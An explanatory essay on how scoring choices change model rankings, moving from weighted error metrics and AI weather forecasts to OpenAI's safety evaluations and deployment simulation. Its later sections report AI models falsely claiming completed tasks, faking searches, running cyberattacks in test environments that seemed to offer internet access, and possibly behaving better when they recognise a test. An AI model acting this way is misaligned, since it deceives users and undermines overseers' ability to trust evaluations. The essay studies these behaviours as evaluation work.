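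The root-mean-square score is the square root of this total, so with fixed weights it depends only on a system's mean error and on how much its errors vary. For the X-ray systems with equal weights:

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 20.7 | **15** | 16 |
| Square of the mean | 427 | **225** | 256 |
| Variance across conditions | 241 | 200 | **0** |
| Mean square (sum of the two rows above) | 668 | 425 | **256** |

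B's mean error is one point lower than C's, which reduces its score on the squared scale by 31, but its variance adds 200. A system with a mean error of 15 can beat C only if the standard deviation of its errors is below √31, or about 5.6 points, and B's is 14.1.

Lowering an error always improves the root-mean-square score, even when it makes the errors more uneven. If B's error on the familiar scanner fell from 5 to 0, the variance of its errors would rise to 239, but its mean square would still fall, from 425 to 417.

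The power mean from the first section, M_r = (w₁e₁^r + w₂e₂^r + …)^(1/r), is the weighted mean at r = 1 and the root-mean-square score at r = 2, and it approaches the worst-condition score as r grows. A system's power mean rises with r unless its errors are all equal. With equal weights, B's rises from 15 at r = 1 to 20.6 at r = 2 and 26.6 at r = 4, approaching 35, while C's stays at 16. The two cross at r ≈ 1.16, so a penalty only slightly harsher than the plain mean puts C ahead. Under the use-frequency weights, they crossed just below r = 5.

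Few people have a view about the right value of r, but they may have one about how much an improvement in one condition should count relative to another. With equal weights, a small improvement in a condition with error e counts in proportion to e^(r−1). System A's error is 40 on the bedside machine and 2 on the familiar scanner, so squaring (r = 2) makes a small improvement on the bedside machine count 20 times as much as the same improvement on the familiar scanner. At r = 3 it counts 400 times as much. An evaluator who finds the 20-to-1 ratio absurd shouldn't square the errors.

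### Squaring condition errors and squaring predictions

"Root mean square" can also mean squaring the error of each individual prediction before averaging. If every prediction is either right or wrong, squaring changes nothing, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. Forty misread images out of 100 give a mean squared error of 0.40, the same as the error rate. The penalty described above appears only when the evaluator squares each condition's error rate after calculating it.

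With measured quantities, squaring each prediction's error gives large errors much more weight. A temperature forecast that is 10 degrees off counts as much as 100 forecasts that are each one degree off. The Brier score does the same for probabilities by squaring the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't). A forecast of 60% for an event that doesn't occur gets a penalty of 0.36, and a forecast of 99% gets 0.98.

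Squaring also changes which forecast is best. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the afternoon will reach 40°C and a 70% chance that it will reach only 30°C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean, 33°C, even though the temperature will not be 33°C. Its expected squared error is 21, compared with 30 for a forecast of 30°C and 70 for a forecast of 40°C. A model trained to minimize squared error therefore learns to forecast milder extremes than those that occur.

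### Who forecasts record-breaking weather best?

This effect is central to a dispute about AI weather models. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), first posted in August 2025 as *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared several of them with HRES. HRES is the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and works from physical equations. The AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi learned from past weather, mostly from 1979 to 2017.

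Over all land outside the Antarctic region in 2020, the AI models had lower root-mean-square errors than HRES for wind speed at nearly all lead times (how far ahead the forecast looks). All but Pangu-Weather also had lower errors for temperature at most lead times. Zhang and colleagues then kept only the moments when the weather broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and calendar month, which left 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. HRES had the lowest errors for all three kinds of record at almost every lead time, and the pattern was the same in 2018. The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record.

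The overall score did not reveal this, even though it squared every error, because heat records are so rare. With 244,450 grid cells and two times of day, a year has about 179 million combinations of place and time, and only one in 1,100 was a heat record. Even if squared errors on heat records were ten times the average, those records would contribute less than 1% of the total, so squaring individual errors is not a substitute for giving a rare condition its own weight.

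But a condition made up of observed records has a flaw known as the forecaster's dilemma. Someone who predicted 40°C every day in the example above would score perfectly on the hot days, and the false alarms would not count. Zhang and colleagues recognize the problem and report that HRES also did better when they counted both missed records and false alarms at a range of thresholds. It also did better on cases where HRES and GraphCast both forecast a record, but this last check is weak because it leaves out every false alarm that HRES raised alone.

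Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, a group that includes the first author of the earlier comparison, scored the same forecasts in several ways. They tested HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a newer AI model, Aurora, on the weather of 2022. When they took squared errors on observed records only, HRES generally won. They also used a threshold-weighted squared error, which counts false alarms as well. At longer lead times HRES did considerably worse on it than all three AI models, and Aurora generally did best. The results for heat records explain the reversal:

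| Model | Records missed | Forecast records that did not happen | Records forecast for each one observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | **47%** | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |
| Aurora | 73% | **29%** | 0.38 |

HRES misses the fewest records and raises the most false alarms, so the ranking depends on how heavily the score weights each error. Many users would reject the weights implied by the threshold-weighted score. Suppose the forecast is one degree on one side of the record and the actual temperature is one degree on the other. The ordinary squared error is 4 either way. The threshold-weighted score is 1 for a miss and 3 for a false alarm, although a missed heat wave is usually the worse mistake. False alarms accounted for 86% of HRES's score on heat records.

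Biegert and colleagues' third score corrects each model's systematic errors before scoring, and HRES had no consistent advantage or disadvantage on it. They conclude that the models contain roughly the same information about when a record is likely (Pangu-Weather somewhat less) and differ mainly in how readily they forecast one. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used the same kind of correction with other variables and thresholds, and found that the AI models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, gave the most informative forecasts in most settings.

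Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object to the original comparison. They argue that an AI model trained on squared error estimates the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES computes one possible outcome, so the two do different tasks. They instead compared systems that give probabilities. For forecasts three days ahead, the Brier scores of two AI models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, were 24% and 21% better on heat records than those of the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2.

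A standard statistical correction brought the physics-based figure down to 9–16%, which closed the gap in outright misses. The corrected ensemble still had worse Brier scores than either AI model. Zhang and colleagues had expected probabilistic AI models to have similar trouble with records, since they learn from the same history, but they didn't for heat in 2022. The advantage of HRES is therefore a result about single-valued forecasts, scored mostly on the records that occurred.

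### Is there a reason to square?

Suppose the evaluator knows each condition's share of use, fₖ, and the average cost of one mistake there, cₖ. The expected cost per case is then

f₁c₁e₁ + f₂c₂e₂ + …

which is a linear score. If mistakes in some condition do more harm, that belongs in its weight. Squaring adds something else, since it makes the price of a mistake depend on how many other mistakes the same system makes in that condition. On the bedside machine, A's average misread image adds 2.5 times as much to its mean square as C's does, because A's error is 40 and C's is 16. The patients are no worse off for being A's.

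Harm sometimes does grow faster than the number of errors. If a hospital's second readers can recheck only a limited number of scans a day, extra mistakes do little damage until the readers run out of time, and then every further mistake gets through. An evaluator with evidence of this could square the errors, though a curve fitted to the readers' actual capacity would be better.

The more common defense is that nobody knows the future mix of conditions. An evaluator might start from equal weights and ask how bad a system's average error could get if the real weights p₁ to p_K were somewhat different. One way to limit the difference is

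K × [(p₁ − 1/K)² + … + (p_K − 1/K)²] ≤ ρ

This is a chi-square distance. Its square root is the typical relative change in a weight, so ρ = 0.01 allows changes of about 10%. Within that limit, the worst average error is

ē + √(ρs²)

Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, give a short derivation, for training models rather than for scoring them. Write each weight as 1/K + uₖ. The changes uₖ add up to zero, so the average error is ē + Σuₖ(eₖ − ē). The limit says that the squares of the changes add up to at most ρ/K, and the squares of the deviations eₖ − ē add up to Ks². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of products can't exceed the square root of (ρ/K) × Ks², which is √(ρs²). It reaches that value when the changes are proportional to the deviations:

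pₖ = (1/K) × [1 + √ρ(eₖ − ē)/s]

These weights must not be negative, so the formula is exact only if √ρ(ē − e_min) ≤ s, where e_min is the system's lowest error. It fails when the evaluator allows large changes and one condition is far better than the rest. With errors of 2, 20 and 20, the formula is exact up to ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 1 it gives 22.5, but no mix of these conditions can have an average error above 20. Duchi and Namkoong show that the formula never understates the worst case and overstates it by at most ρ times the range of the errors. Beyond the exact range, the formula's value can also rise when an error falls. If the error of 2 in this example improves to 1, the value at ρ = 1 rises to 22.6.

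By the formula, C's worst case is 16 at every ρ and B's is 15 + √(200ρ), so they tie at ρ = 0.005. At that ρ, B's worst mix gives the bedside machine 36.7% of the weight, which is the break-even share from the first section.

So uncertainty about the mix is a reason to penalize variation, but not quite a reason to use the root-mean-square score, which combines the mean and the variance differently from the worst case over the allowed mixes. A hypothetical system with an error of 20 on every machine has a better root-mean-square score than B, 20 to 20.6. But if the evaluator allows mixes up to ρ = 0.1, which lets the bedside machine's weight reach 48%, B's worst case is 15 + √20, or about 19.5, and B is better because the other system's error is still 20. The root-mean-square score equals the worst case at ρ ≈ 0.16 for B and ρ ≈ 0.11 for A, so using it in effect allows the mix to vary more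 for B than for A.

Starting from equal weights is a problem too. The hospital group expects 90%, 8% and 2%, and including that mix requires ρ = 1.45. B's worst case is then 32, though its expected error in use is 5.6. Starting from the expected weights makes more sense. A theorem in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives an approximation for small changes from any starting weights. For the chi-square distance, which now divides each squared change by the starting weight, the worst case is the weighted mean plus √ρ times the weighted standard deviation. That is 4.2 + 7.1√ρ for A and 5.6 + 4.2√ρ for B, so A has the lower worst case until ρ ≈ 0.24.

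Even this comparison makes A's lead look safer than it is, because it uses a different worst mix for each system, and the hospitals will have only one mix. At ρ = 0.24, A's worst mix has 17% of images from the newer scanner and 7% from the bedside machine, while B's has 7% and 9%. To find out whether B could overtake A, the evaluator should apply the formula to the differences between their errors. These differences have a weighted mean of −1.4 and a standard deviation of 5.0, so B can match A at ρ ≈ 0.08, with about 15% of images from the newer scanner and 3% from the bedside machine.

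The formula uses the standard deviation only because of how the evaluator measured changes in the weights. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that for small changes, the penalty is proportional to the standard deviation under smooth measures such as chi-square. Under total variation, which adds up the absolute changes in the weights, half the range between the highest and lowest errors replaces the standard deviation. If 5% of the weight can move from any condition to any other, B's worst case is 15 + 0.05 × 30 = 16.5. This version is easier to explain to a hospital manager, and errors between the two extremes affect it only through the mean.

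### Small samples inflate squared errors

So far the condition errors have been exact, but evaluators estimate them from a limited number of cases. If a condition's true error is e, written as a fraction, the error measured on n independent cases is right on average. Its square is too high on average:

expected square = e² + e(1 − e)/n

The extra term is the sampling variance of the measured error. For a true error of 5% measured on 20 cases, e² is 0.0025 and the extra term is 0.0024, so the expected square is nearly double the true square. With 1,000 cases, the expected square is 2% too high.

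The bias can change a ranking because it isn't the same for every system. The expected square equals (1 − 1/n)e² + e/n, a blend of the squared error and the plain error. With one case per condition, only the plain error remains, which is why squaring right-or-wrong outcomes has no effect. With a few cases, the score is still partly the plain mean. Suppose one system has an error of 10% in every condition, and another has 2% in half of them and 14.5% in the rest. The first has the better true root-mean-square error, 10.0% against 10.4%. But with 20 cases per condition, the expected mean squares are 0.0145 for the first and 0.0143 for the second, so the second looks slightly better.

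A simple correction is to use the unbiased estimate of e², x(x − 1)/[n(n − 1)], where x is the number of mistakes a system makes on n cases. One mistake in 20 then counts as zero instead of 0.0025, which looks odd for a single condition but averages out correctly over many.

Measures of how much performance differs between groups have the same bias. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that sampling noise inflates several of them, including the variance and the largest gap, so a model can appear to treat groups unequally when it doesn't. For the variance, *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) gives a correction from meta-analysis, which combines results from many studies. The evaluator subtracts the groups' average sampling variance from the observed variance and replaces a negative result with zero. The report also warns against comparing uncorrected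 values across different ways of grouping the data, since finer groups are noisier.

Sampling noise especially affects the worst-condition score, because the highest of several measured errors tends to be one that chance has raised. If a system has a true error of 10% in each of ten conditions, its expected worst-condition score is 14.8% with 100 test cases per condition and still about 11.5% with 1,000.

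### How WILDS chose its scores

Koh and colleagues picked a different score for nearly every kind of problem in WILDS, and their reasons are still useful for choosing one. They scored land-use classification from satellite images by accuracy in the worst region. The data contain far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas, and the researchers wanted models that would work equally well outside the regions with the most data. With only five regions, the minimum is also easy to interpret.

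In the WILDS task of predicting star ratings from product reviews, each of the thousands of reviewers is a condition. The score is the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers, which the model meets or exceeds for nine reviewers in ten. A minimum over so many people would depend on a single unusual reviewer. For recognizing animals in photographs from automatic cameras, WILDS uses macro F1, the plain mean of the F1-scores for each species. Rare and endangered species are the most important to monitor, but they would barely affect a pooled score. The equal weights apply to species, although the distribution shift is between camera locations.

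A percentile is less erratic than a minimum, but noise still affects it. If every reviewer had a true accuracy of 72%, measured on 75 reviews each, chance alone would put the 10th percentile near 65%. In WILDS, an ordinarily trained model averaged 71.9% and had a 10th percentile of 53.8%, so some of an 18-point gap like that may come from chance rather than real differences between reviewers. A percentile also stays the same if the bottom tenth of users go from poor service to none, while the average over the bottom tenth would fall.

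The gap between average and worst performance was widest for a dataset used to detect toxic online comments. Ordinary training gave 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% for the worst group, with groups based on the demographic identities that a comment mentions. Group DRO, a training method that minimizes the loss on the worst group, raised the worst-group accuracy to 70.0%. It scored below ordinary training on the other nine datasets, including the satellite dataset, where its accuracy in the worst region was 30.8%, compared with 32.3% for ordinary training. Worst-region accuracy is similar to what Group DRO tries to improve, but the method targets the worst group in the training data, and the test images were from later years.

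### When the worst location is always zero

*Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a new method, LADDER, on two of these datasets. LADDER trains a separate classifier for each source of training data and weights the classifiers by how closely their sources resemble the new images. On the satellite images, LADDER had the best accuracy both on average and in the worst region, but the order of the methods below it depended on the score. ARM-CML, which adjusts its predictions to a batch of unlabeled new images, beat ordinary training on average accuracy, 47.9% to 46.7%, but lost to it in the worst region, 29.5% to 30.7%. These figures are means of five training runs. The difference in average accuracy is more than twice its standard error, while the difference in the worst region is about equal to its standard error, so only ARM-CML's lead in average accuracy is reasonably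 secure.

On the wildlife photographs, the worst-location score could not rank the methods, because every method had an accuracy of 0% in its worst location. Some locations have only a handful of photographs, and even a decent classifier can get all of them wrong by chance. A classifier with a true accuracy of 60% will miss all three photographs from a location about 6% of the time, and with ten such locations it has a 48% chance of scoring 0% in at least one.

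Jiang and colleagues therefore set a minimum of 50 photographs, which left 35 locations and 42,477 photographs. The table shows four of the methods, with macro F1 multiplied by 100. "Sample gate" is a variant of LADDER that chooses the weights separately for each photograph.

| Method | Accuracy, all photographs | Macro F1 | Mean accuracy, 35 locations | Worst of the 35 locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
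| Ordinary training | 42.3 | 11.2 | 33.3 | 0.2 |
| ARM-CML | 54.1 | **14.7** | 49.5 | 1.8 |
| LADDER, sample gate | 58.0 | 14.4 | 48.2 | **2.0** |
| LADDER | **61.7** | 11.6 | **50.0** | 1.0 |

LADDER beats ARM-CML by more than 7 points when every photograph counts equally, but loses by 3 when every species counts equally. Both differences are about eight times their standard errors, so this reversal is very unlikely to be due to chance. On the plain mean over locations, the two are nearly tied. LADDER is the better choice for sorting the most photographs correctly, and ARM-CML is better for monitoring rare species.

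Even with a minimum group size, the worst-location score stayed near zero for every method. The differences between methods in the last column are about as large as the variation between training runs, so they don't establish a ranking. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the minimum with the mean over the larger locations, which is steadier but doesn't measure performance at the worst location. A classifier with a true accuracy of even 20% would almost never get 50 independent photographs all wrong. Photographs from one camera often show the same animal, so they aren't fully independent, but worst-location scores this close to zero still suggest that the classifiers fail at some locations, which the mean of 50% doesn't show.

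The cut-off also affects the score. For LADDER, minimums of 25, 50, 100 and 200 photographs gave means of 51.5%, 50.0%, 47.8% and 51.6%. That range of almost 4 points is much larger than LADDER's 0.5-point lead over ARM-CML. The check covers only LADDER, so it doesn't show whether ARM-CML would move ahead at another cut-off.

An evaluator who needs a worst-condition score should set a minimum number of cases per condition before seeing any results, based on the precision required. At an error rate of 20%, 50 cases give a standard error of 5.7 percentage points and 400 give 2 points. Smaller conditions can be listed separately. If every system fails almost completely on the worst remaining condition, that condition can't help the evaluator choose between them, and the next step is to look at individual cases to find out why they fail.

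## Safety scores from difficult prompts and from representative use

Evaluators can give rare conditions most of the weight by filling a test with rare cases, without choosing a weighting formula. Many safety tests for chatbots work this way. Developers collect or write prompts likely to produce bad replies, then report the share of replies that are bad. Every prompt counts equally, although users rarely send prompts like these.

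Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 prompts in use are difficult. Model P fails on 10% of the difficult prompts and on 5 per 100,000 of the ordinary ones. Model Q fails on 5% of the difficult prompts and on 30 per 100,000 of the ordinary ones. A test made only of difficult prompts ranks Q first, with half as many failures as P. In use, P fails on about 15 prompts per 100,000 and Q on about 35. Q would be safer only if difficult prompts made up more than about 0.5% of use, five times their actual share.

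The choice of prompts can also favor newer models. If a developer builds a test from prompts on which its current model failed, that model starts with a failure rate near 100%. A new model that fails just as often in use, but on partly different prompts, will look safer. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, acknowledges this effect. Two older models scored lower on a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals), which OpenAI expected because the prompts were designed to work on earlier models.

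### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company's models had nearly perfect scores on its standard test of requests for disallowed content, such as hate or advice on committing crimes, so the test was no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety. OpenAI replaced it with a harder test, the Production Benchmarks, made up of conversations, often with many turns, based on real ChatGPT use. Another AI model grades the replies, and the score is the share of replies that do not violate OpenAI's policies.

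OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) says that the company built these tests around cases its existing models were not yet handling ideally. It warns, "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic."

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) lists failure rates on these "Challenging Prompts" beside the rates in actual use. GPT-5.4 violated the harassment policy on 21% of the difficult prompts and in 0.063% of ordinary replies, a ratio of about 330 to 1. The ratio varies a lot between categories. On the difficult prompts, GPT-5.4 failed 2.5 times as often on violence as on sexual content, but in actual use it committed sexual content violations eight times as often as violence violations.

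The study's figures can be combined into two aggregate scores for each of four models. The first is the mean failure rate on difficult prompts across nine categories of disallowed content. The second is the total number of violations in representative use across the same categories.

| Model | Failures on difficult prompts | Violations per 100,000 replies in use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.7% (3rd) | **195 (1st)** |
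| GPT-5.1 | 11.4% (4th) | 233 (3rd) |
| GPT-5.2 | **5.5% (1st)** | 225 (2nd) |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.4% (2nd) | 274 (4th) |

GPT-5.4 ranks second on difficult prompts but last in representative use, while GPT-5 ranks third on difficult prompts but first in representative use. Both scores weight the nine categories equally, so category weights can't explain the difference in rankings. Changes in what people asked may explain part of it, since each model's rate in representative use covers only the months when that model was in service. The small difference between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in representative use could be due to chance.

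OpenAI still evaluates its models on difficult prompts. The GPT-6 Astra card, from September 2026, repeats the warning about error rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October, also have sections on evaluations with challenging prompts. Since GPT-5.4, OpenAI has also published estimates based on ordinary conversations for several models.

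### Simulating a release

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. It samples real conversations at random, so each kind of conversation gets a weight close to its share of recent use. The method has five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message. Software first removes identifying information.
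2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Have a grader model label every reply for each known kind of misbehavior. The share of flagged replies is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real replies and compare the results with the forecast.

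The main test was a forecast for GPT-5.4 in 20 categories. Eleven cover harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the other nine cover deceptive behavior, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The researchers also made forecasts for earlier releases after the fact. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4.

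These conversations are only part of OpenAI's traffic. The sample excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. It also excluded the coding product Codex and the API, through which other companies' software uses the models.

The team registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release, and replaced them on April 20 after making the simulation more realistic. The model was public by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes.

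### How the forecasts compared with real use

OpenAI had difficult prompts for nine of the categories, which gives 27 comparisons across three model changes. In 13 of them, the rate in use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these 13, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. The table shows some of the 27 comparisons, with rates per 100,000 replies for use and simulation.

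| Change of model | Category | In use | Simulated | Failures on difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | Hate | 11.4 → 38.0 | 12.2 → 20.2 | 11.7% → 15.9% |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 → 19.7 | 26.1 → 14.3 | 1.8% → 4.1% |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Sexual content | 53.0 → 88.7 | 56.2 → 37.8 | 6.6% → 3.9% |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Extremism | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0.0% → 0.0% |
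| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Harassment | 56.0 → 63.4 | 37.6 → 36.5 | 19.0% → 21.0% |

The ranking of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 clearly reverses for violent wrongdoing, which means helping with violent crimes. GPT-5.1 failed more than twice as often as GPT-5 on the difficult prompts but 44% less often in representative use.

Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts were in the extremism category. None of the four models failed on the extremism prompts, so the test could not show any change. Without that category, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. Part of the original gap therefore comes from one category where the difficult prompts had become too easy.

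In the other 14 comparisons, where the rate changed less, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times. The simulation was more accurate only when the change was large, and an evaluator can't know before a release which changes will be large.

The simulation also did worse than the difficult prompts on the total over all nine categories. The mean failure rate on difficult prompts moved in the same direction as the total in real use at all three releases. The simulated total moved in the right direction at the first two, but from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 it fell by 6% while the real total rose by 22%. Sexual content and harassment are the most common violations, so they dominate the total, and the simulation got the direction wrong for both. Three releases are too few to say which method predicts totals better.

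In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of category and release. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well as the simulation. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this assumption. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories but had no advantage overall (p = 0.66).

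That result depends on how the researchers combined the categories. They scored each forecast by its negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable the observed count would be if the forecast were correct, and averaged the scores with equal weights. Differences in this score tend to be larger for common behaviors, so those behaviors have more influence on the average despite the equal weights. The simulation forecast 127 invented facts per 100,000 replies, the previous model's rate was 268, and the actual rate was 322. Without the invented-facts category, the simulation would have had the better average. The two methods are nearly tied on the geometric mean of the factors by which their forecasts missed, at 1.75 for the simulation and 1.80 for the forecast that rates would not change.

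The simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But this comparison favors the simulation, because that forecast is necessarily off by at least a factor of 1.5 in all 11.

The researchers also used the difficult-prompt scores to forecast rates in use, by fitting a line in each category to the results of three earlier models. The simulation came closer to the actual rates in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). They don't count this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the difficult-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes. A line fitted to three points is also a weak baseline.

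### Why the largest errors occurred

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but 35.2 occurred, about 21 times as many.

A forecast like this can fail because people's conversations have changed or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. To separate these causes, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 in the simulator on conversations from its own period of use. The ratio of forecast to actual rate is then the product of two parts:

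forecast / actual = (rate on GPT-5.2's conversations / rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's conversations / actual rate)

The first three rates come from GPT-5.4 in the simulator, so only the conversations differ between the two rates in the first fraction. The second fraction compares the simulated environment with the real one. The largest errors came mainly from the simulated environment. If it had matched the real one perfectly, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

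Even the right weights can't correct this kind of error, just as they couldn't correct for the miscalibrated hospital scanner. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real product, and say they have since fixed it. Tools are a harder problem because the result of a web search or a file edit depends on things outside the conversation.

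For coding agents, the researchers had another language model imitate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model then tried to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated runs. It wrongly picked the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model had none of these resources.

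The mix of conversations mattered less, which is encouraging, but the evidence comes from successive models in one product. A new tool or a much more capable model could change what people ask for. Williams and colleagues also found that the typical misbehavior rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. They suggest sampling only the most recent conversations.

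### A version with public conversations

Outside evaluators can't sample OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats. Its creators gave people free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish the conversations. With 100,000 of these conversations, the forecasts for three GPT-5 models were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

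Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. In each category, they ranked the models by misbehavior rate on WildChat and again by misbehavior rate in use. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.57. The errors were much larger in six categories related to work with tools, such as lying about tool results, and WildChat contains little of that work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

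One of their results suggests that difficult and ordinary prompts can rank models in much the same way. They ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned reply. They compared the resulting ranking with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates artificial conversations to bring out serious misbehavior. Eleven models appeared in both tests, and 53 of the 55 pairs they form were in the same order in both.

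Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between results from ordinary chats and from Petri. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency toward safe behavior that also matters in dangerous situations. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as inventing facts, in which case the agreement is little evidence about serious misbehavior. They don't know which is right. The models may also differ more from one another than successive GPT-5 releases do, and large differences in score often remain when the weights change. Replacing the judge with OpenAI's o3 hardly changed the ranking, but both judges are from OpenAI and could share a preference for its models.

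### The case for difficult prompts

A representative sample contains few failures, so it needs to be very large. An evaluator needs about 400,000 replies from each of two models for a difference between 10 and 15 bad replies per 100,000 to be twice its standard error. If the same models fail on 10% and 15% of a set of difficult prompts, about 350 prompts are enough. The smaller sample is useful only if the difficult prompts rank the models in the same order as representative use does, which they didn't for violent wrongdoing.

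Some failures are so rare that a representative sample will probably miss them. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Evaluators can sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for it with weights, but this helps only if the past conversations contain situations that would trigger the failure.

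Past use is also a poor guide to deliberate attacks. Someone who finds a prompt that gets past a model's refusals can reuse or publish it, so a prompt that was absent from last month's conversations may become common. A test of whether a model can resist such attacks therefore has to include them, however rare they were in past use.

OpenAI reports in the GPT-6 Astra card that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to be available by accident. When the instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits, Astra carried out attacks in 60 of 499 runs, such as trying to get malicious code into an outside software project. Few ordinary users would create such a situation, so a representative sample would probably miss this behavior. However, Astra often wrote in its reasoning that the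 environment might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected Astra's actions.

Artificial tests are often easy for models to recognize. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled as tests at least 98.9% of the conversations from each group of traditional tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test will look safer than it is. The Production Benchmarks should have less of this problem because their prompts come from real conversations, but the comparison did not include them.

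False alarms from the grader are usually a bigger problem for representative samples than for difficult prompts. Suppose 10 of every 100,000 replies are bad and the grader catches them all, but also flags one acceptable reply in 10,000. About half of its flags will be wrong. If 10% of replies to difficult prompts were bad, the same grader's false alarms would hardly matter. Grader mistakes concentrated in one kind of prompt can still distort a difficult test. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hate, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

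### Which questions the two tests answer

An evaluator can use a representative sample to estimate how often users will encounter a known kind of failure, and which of two models will produce fewer of them, if the failure appears often enough in the sample to be counted. Difficult prompts test how a model behaves in situations that the evaluator chose because they are dangerous or have caused trouble before. They can also show whether particular known failures have been fixed in a new model. The evaluator can't use them to estimate a failure rate for ordinary use without also knowing how common such prompts are and how often the model fails on other prompts.

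OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes both tests, which showed changes in different categories. On difficult prompts, the new models performed much like earlier ones except on gore. OpenAI ran the simulation only for the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol. It forecast 40% more violations for sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health. These were the only statistically significant changes, but OpenAI used a lenient threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for testing many categories. With ten categories and no real changes, up to one false alarm would be expected.

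In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the greater attention to ordinary traffic, because hateful statements that users can extract with effort matter little if they are rare in practice. Judging harm by how rarely it occurs is reasonable for hateful statements, but it would be a bad rule for help with biological weapons, where a single success could be disastrous.

To evaluate GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehavior and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. On OpenAI's deliberately difficult workplace tests, Astra had bad outcomes in 3.4% of cases and Sol in 18.8%. Astra ranks first on both tests, but its failure rate is about half of Sol's on the coding tasks and less than a fifth of Sol's on the workplace tests.

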